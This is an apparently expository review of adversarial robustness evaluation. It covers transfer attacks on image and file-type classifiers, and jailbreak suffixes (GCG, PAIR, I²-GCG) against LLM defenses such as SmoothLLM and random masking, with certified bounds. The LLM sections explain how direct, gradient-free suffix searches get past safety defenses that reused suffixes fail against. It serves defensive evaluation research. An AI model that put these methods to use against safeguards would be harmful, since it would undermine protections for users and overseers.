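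Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, used far more targets in a similar test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They made 100 adversarial examples for each of 1,000 images on one network, then tested them on 100 other networks that differed only in their starting weights. For each example, they calculated the share of networks it fooled. The standard deviation of this share was 0.18 over all examples but averaged only 0.02 among examples of the same image, so how often an example transferred depended mostly on the image. An evaluator with limited computation will probably learn more by adding images than by making more examples of the same ones.

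Katzir and Elovici conclude that the danger from transfer is exaggerated, because an attacker who must not fail cannot know whether a given example will work on a secret model. But an evaluator only needs the average success rate. The attack in their study also produced examples very close to the decision boundary of a single source network, and such examples tend to be fragile.

### When the estimate has settled

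A curve of transfer success against the number of source models can show whether the attack still has room to improve. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) plotted such curves for attacks on 1 to 64 ImageNet classifiers at once. They tested whether the examples made other models predict a chosen wrong label, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Their source models had many different architectures, so the numbers don't apply to siblings that differ only in their seeds, but the shape of the curve is informative.

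Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of source models, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Adding one model at a time can therefore make success appear to have plateaued when it is still rising. If each doubling adds 8 points, for example, going from 32 to 33 models adds less than half a point, while going from 32 to 64 adds the full 8. Evaluators should therefore double the number of models and check whether success still rises.

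When Liu and colleagues used few source models, their results also varied a lot depending on which models they chose. A curve from one set of siblings can rise or flatten by chance, so the evaluator should repeat at least the first few points with different seeds. The evaluator must score on siblings that were not used in the attack. With ten siblings, for example, an evaluator could attack up to five together and score on the other five.

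A curve can also flatten because the attack has stalled. Liu and colleagues found that, with ordinary averaging, the gradients of many models increasingly canceled out until the attack stopped making progress. They avoided this with an optimizer that favors directions common to the models. A stalled attack should also do badly on the models used to create it, so the evaluator should report success on those too. Adding siblings should improve the average result, so if examples made on 16 siblings transfer less well than examples made on 8, the larger attack probably has an optimization problem.

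Adding ordinary classifiers as source models also helped Liu and colleagues attack defended models, raising success by more than 20% on adversarially trained networks and by more than 30% on DiffPure. None of the source models included the defense, so even with many of them, success can level off below what a direct attack would achieve.

### Larger differences between the public and secret models

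Nasr and colleagues also tried making the secret model differ from the public one in more than its seed.

| Difference from the public model | Attack on one source model | Attack on many source models |
|---|---|---|
| Seed only | 35% success with ten bytes | Approaches the direct attack |
| Architecture | Less success than with the same architecture | More success, but not guaranteed |
| Which bytes the model reads | Much less success | Over 90% success, using up to 4,096 models |
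| Gradients trained to differ | Less success | Far fewer bytes needed for 90% success |

The last row concerns ensembles whose members learn to resist each other's adversarial examples. All four defenses looked better against one source model than against many. In the third row, each of the attacker's models read a slightly different selection of bytes because the defender's selection was secret.

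Adversarial training was less practical. The researchers trained a secret model on adversarial examples generated using the public one, with up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes changed. Accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99% to 97% with 10 bytes and to below 90% with 15. Attacks still reached nearly 100% success when they changed more bytes than the training examples had.

### The defense that Google deployed

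The defense that Google adopted scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before passing them to the network. It uses a single round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten. With more rounds, accuracy dropped sharply, presumably because similar files no longer gave the network similar inputs. One round adds less than a microsecond per file.

To test it, Nasr and colleagues trained 512 substitute models with different keys and seeds and attacked them together. The attack had to change 50 bytes to reach a 20% success rate. Some of these successes may not be due to transfer, because changing many bytes at random also causes Magika to make mistakes.

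This is much stronger evidence than a test on one sibling, but it doesn't show that 20% is close to the most an attacker could achieve. The attack on the defense that changed which bytes the model reads used up to 4,096 source models, eight times as many. Encryption also has no natural gradient, so the joint attack may have been weak on its own source models. Its success rate on the 512 substitutes would help show whether the keyed models share few weaknesses.

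Nasr and colleagues claim only that the defense keeps an attacker from benefiting from the public model. They acknowledge that someone with full access to the deployed system, including the key, could still succeed, and that attacking the deployed model directly works better than transfer. Replacing a leaked key would probably mean retraining the network, since it learns from bytes scrambled with that key.

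## Language models that randomize their input

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway. An attacker can make one by appending a suffix to the harmful request, using automated search to find a string of odd-looking characters that works. The suffix corresponds to the perturbation in an image, and its length is the budget.

These suffixes often stop working when a few characters change, so some defenses randomly change characters in the input. In early tests, one such defense reduced the success rate of suffixes made on undefended models to below 1%. A later direct attack on the same defense succeeded about a third of the time.

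### SmoothLLM

The best-known defense of this kind comes from Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*. It wraps around an existing language model and handles a prompt as follows:

1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt, typically 20 or fewer, and randomly alter $q$ percent of the characters in each.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Use an automatic judge to label each answer as jailbroken or safe.
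4. If more than half are jailbroken, return one of those. Otherwise return one of the safe answers.

Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM mainly against greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a gradient-guided search for suffixes. They ran GCG on the undefended models, stored the suffixes and tested them on SmoothLLM. Reusing the suffixes saved computation because making one took about 256,000 queries to the model, while testing it on ten altered copies of the prompt takes ten. Without the defense, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests with Vicuna and about half with Llama 2, both open models. Both rates fell below 1% when SmoothLLM replaced random characters and used more than six copies.

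They also tested GCG and PAIR, which produces jailbreaks in ordinary language, on a public benchmark. The benchmark supplies ready-made attack prompts, so these were presumably reused too. The table shows attack success with ten copies and 5% of characters changed.

| Model | GCG, undefended | GCG, SmoothLLM | PAIR, undefended | PAIR, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58% | 1% | 82% | 47% |
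| Llama 2 | 2% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 1% | 76% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 1% | 0% | 50% | 25% |

Although nobody had optimized PAIR prompts to withstand the noise, they survived it much better, probably because a sentence with a few typos keeps its meaning. Ji, Hou and colleagues responded to such attacks in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* with a defense that combines the model's answers to several reworded copies of a prompt.

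Robey and colleagues also adapted GCG to their defense. GCG takes gradients with respect to tokens, the short chunks of text that a language model reads. Random character changes alter the number of tokens, so gradients from different copies of a prompt have different sizes and GCG can't average them. They therefore built a substitute for SmoothLLM that randomizes the suffix's tokens. They ran GCG on the substitute's average loss over several random copies, then tested the resulting suffixes on the real SmoothLLM. They plotted the success rates without listing them, and concluded that these suffixes were "no stronger" than the ones made on the undefended model.

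The adapted test was therefore also a transfer test. The substitute changes whole tokens in the suffix, whereas SmoothLLM changes characters anywhere in the prompt. As with Mixup Inference, adapting the attack most likely brought no gain because the attack was weak. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the result without a stronger test. In the journal version, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2025) claim "improved robustness" rather than the state of the art, as they had earlier, but they still describe SmoothLLM as resistant to adaptive GCG attacks.

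### Why a few characters matter so much

A language model processes text as a sequence of token numbers, not letters. Changing one character can split a token into several others, which changes the sequence. GCG optimizes a suffix for one exact sequence, and its objective doesn't reward suffixes that also work on nearby sequences.

A test without any randomness shows how large this effect can be. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked a Llama-3-8B model behind a filter that rejects unnatural text. Their attack succeeded on 88.0% of requests. Success fell to 9.3% when they did not ensure that the model would split the finished prompt into the same tokens as during the search. The target was the same easily broken, deterministic system both times. This is much like the images that stopped fooling Inception-v3 after a one-pixel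 enlargement.

Robey and colleagues' theoretical guarantee for SmoothLLM depends on this fragility. They assume that an attack fails on a copy exactly when at least $k$ characters of the suffix have changed. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that this happens in one copy, and let $X$ be the number of safe copies. $X$ then behaves like the number of heads in $N$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $\alpha$. SmoothLLM blocks the attack if at least half of the copies are safe, which has probability

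$$\Pr\big[X \ge N/2\big], \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}(N, \alpha).$$

In their Llama 2 tests, prompts averaged 168 characters, including a 96-character suffix. Changing 5% of such a prompt means replacing eight characters, some of which fall outside the suffix. With ten copies, their formula gives the following.

| Changed characters needed to disable the suffix | Chance that one copy is safe | Chance that SmoothLLM blocks the attack |
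|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 51% | 66% |
| 8 | 0.9% | practically 0% |

The same defense can be nearly perfect or useless, depending on the suffix. The guarantee therefore applies to the suffixes that GCG produced on an undefended model. An attacker who optimizes for the randomized system would look for suffixes with a large $k$, and the fragility of ordinary GCG suffixes is weak evidence of how hard such suffixes are to find.

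Even ordinary suffixes may keep working after random character changes more often than Robey and colleagues suggest. They report that replacing 10% of a suffix's characters lowers the attack's success rate below 1%. But with only two copies, SmoothLLM returns a jailbroken answer only if both copies are jailbroken, and with 10% of characters replaced, this happened for 13.9% of the Vicuna prompts. At least 13.9% of single copies must therefore have counted as jailbroken. Judge errors may explain some of this, because the judge sometimes counted a reply as a jailbreak when it said that the prompt made no sense.

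The defender can respond to suffixes that withstand more character changes by changing more characters, but this makes the model less accurate on ordinary questions. With 5% of characters replaced in each of 20 copies, Llama 2's score fell from 76.7% to 64.3% on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning where guessing scores 50%.

### Reused and direct attacks on the same defenses

Chen and colleagues ran both kinds of test with their attack, I²-GCG, which searches for a 20-token suffix. In one test they made suffixes on the undefended model and reused them against the defended one, and in the other they attacked through the complete defense. They used 50 harmful requests and counted an answer as a refusal if it contained one of several standard phrases.

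The first four defenses in the table are deterministic. One filters out unnatural text, and the other three add text to the prompt: example refusals, a reminder to behave safely, or an optimized safety prompt. The next two replace or mask each token with 25% probability, then use a text diffusion model to repair the prompt. Each cell gives the refusal rate on reused suffixes, followed by the rate under direct attack. Without a defense, all three models refused 0% of the requests.

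| Defense | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for unnatural text | 98% / 0% | 70% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Example refusals | 96% / 0% | 94% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Safety reminder | 86% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 98% / 0% |
| Optimized safety prompt | 86% / 0% | 98% / 2% | 100% / 0% |
| Random token replacement | 92% / 82% | 100% / 86% | 100% / 82% |
| Random masking | 86% / 86% | 100% / 88% | 100% / 80% |
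| SmoothLLM | – / 62% | – / 68% | – / 64% |

Reusing adversarial examples overestimated the robustness of the deterministic defenses by 70 to 100 points, more than the oblivious attacks on image defenses did. The direct attack lowered refusals by at most 20 points for random replacement and masking. The models are all old now, so the comparison between reused and direct attacks is more useful than the rates themselves.

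The SmoothLLM figures correspond to 32% to 38% attack success, compared with less than 1% with the reused suffixes in 2023. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different model sizes, judges and requests. Still, it casts doubt on the earlier conclusion that adapting the attack doesn't help.

Robey and colleagues had also argued that GCG can't attack SmoothLLM directly because the defense has no usable gradient. Chen and colleagues' attack doesn't need a gradient because it tries random changes and keeps those that lower the loss. On the filtered Llama-3-8B, it succeeded 88.0% of the time, compared with 42.7% for choosing changes by gradient.

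In the same experiment, searching for suffixes on the undefended model instead of the filtered one, with the same number of steps, lowered success from 88.0% to 8.0%. The full attack also reused suffixes by starting each search from the one it had found for the previous request. Without this reuse, success fell to 36.0%. A suffix that fails when reused unchanged can still be a good starting point for a direct attack.

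### Why the remaining robustness is doubtful

Chen and colleagues call their results for the randomized defenses loose upper bounds on robustness. They argue that true robustness should be low because 20 tokens are enough to make a harmful request look harmless to a safety detector. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because if a suffix really makes the request harmless, the detector is right to let it through and the attacker gets no harmful answer.

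Their own measurements are better evidence. On Vicuna with random masking, the direct attack did no better than reused suffixes. The in-context attack (ICA), which puts example exchanges before the request, was far more effective without any adaptation. The defenses made Vicuna easier to jailbreak with ICA. It refused 66% of the ICA prompts when undefended, but only 30% with random masking and 16% with random token replacement.

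ICA adds much more text than a 20-token suffix, so its results don't bound robustness to suffixes. They do show that an 82% refusal rate under I²-GCG doesn't measure the safety of the whole system. Some responses counted as ICA successes may be harmless, because the text repair occasionally turned a harmful request into an innocent one and the model answered it. This can't explain most of the successes, since the same defense refused 98% of the reused GCG prompts.

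Randomness also interferes with the search. At every step, I²-GCG compares 512 candidate suffixes and keeps the best. Suppose a random draw typically shifts a candidate's measured loss by $\sigma$ and the attack scores each candidate on one draw. Even if all 512 are equally good, the winner will appear about $3\sigma$ better than it is, so the attack can easily miss real improvements smaller than that.

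Averaging over $n$ draws reduces this error to about $3\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ but multiplies the work by $n$. On the filtered Llama-3-8B, 100 steps took Chen and colleagues about 11 minutes per request. At the same speed, 500 steps with 20 draws per candidate would take over 18 hours per request, or 38 days for all 50 requests on one processor, not counting the time to repair the text. Such a search might lower the refusal rates considerably, or it might show that some of the protection is real.

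### A lower bound from the noise

Because attacks give only upper bounds, Chen and colleagues also computed certificates, which are proven lower bounds. Unlike the guarantee for SmoothLLM, these certificates don't depend on any assumption about how fragile the attack is. They apply to a safety detector that classifies many noisy copies of a prompt and blocks the prompt if the share classified as harmful reaches a threshold $\tau$.

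In the simplest case, random masking, the noise masks each token independently with probability $\beta$. If the attacker replaces $d$ tokens of a harmful prompt, the noise masks all $d$ of them with probability $\beta^d$. The resulting masked copies are identical to copies of the original prompt with the same tokens masked, so the attacker has no influence on them.

Let $p$ be the share of noisy copies of the original prompt that the detector labels harmful. The copies in which at least one of the $d$ positions stays visible make up a share of $1-\beta^d$, so they contribute at most that much to $p$. The rest of $p$ comes from copies that the attacker can't influence. The score of the attacked prompt is therefore at least

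$$p-(1-\beta^d).$$

For example, let $\beta$ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.99.

| Tokens replaced | Chance that the noise masks them all | Guaranteed score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 24% |
| 2 | 6.25% | 5.25% |
| 3 | 1.56% | 0.56% |
| 4 | 0.39% | 0% |

A detector that blocks prompts at a score of 50% has no guarantee against even one replaced token. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0046%, which certifies this prompt against three replaced tokens. But the detector must then block a prompt even if only about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies looks harmful. Applying that rule reliably takes tens of thousands of copies per prompt, and harmless prompts must almost never trigger it. The researchers chose the threshold using a set of harmless prompts, and caution that this doesn't establish the false-alarm rate for harmless prompts in general. In tests with $\beta$ = 0.1, raising the threshold to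 10% reduced the average certified number of tokens to zero.

With the low threshold and $\beta$ = 0.1, a GPT-4o detector with random token replacement was certified against an average of 2.02 replaced tokens anywhere in the prompt. The researchers estimate that removing about three tokens from the average request is enough to eliminate its harmful meaning, so there isn't much room for improvement on such short requests.

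For suffixes, they left the first ten tokens of the prompt untouched and added noise to everything after them, including some padding where a suffix might go. With $\beta$ = 0.25, the average certificate for a Llama-3-8B detector covered 6.57 replaced tokens with masking, 6.41 replaced tokens with random token replacement, and 5.26 replaced characters with SmoothLLM's character noise. Stronger noise gives larger numbers, but these can be misleading. With $\beta$ = 1, the certificate covers any number of replacements because the detector reads only the first ten tokens of the prompt.

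These certificates can't be subtracted directly from the refusal rates, because they count replaced tokens for a detector, while the refusal rates describe complete systems. For the 20-token suffixes used in the attacks, the formula guarantees a score of only $0.25^{20}$, or about one in a trillion, even if the detector labels every noisy copy of the original as harmful. That is far below the threshold, and the certificate can't cover more than seven tokens at this noise level. The proven refusal rate for random masking against these suffixes is therefore 0%, while the measured rate under the direct attack was 80% to 88%.

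The true rate could lie anywhere in between. Chen and colleagues prove that no certificate for a detector with graded scores can do better if it uses only the score on the original prompt. Narrowing the gap will take either a stronger attack on the randomized system or a certificate that uses more information about the model.
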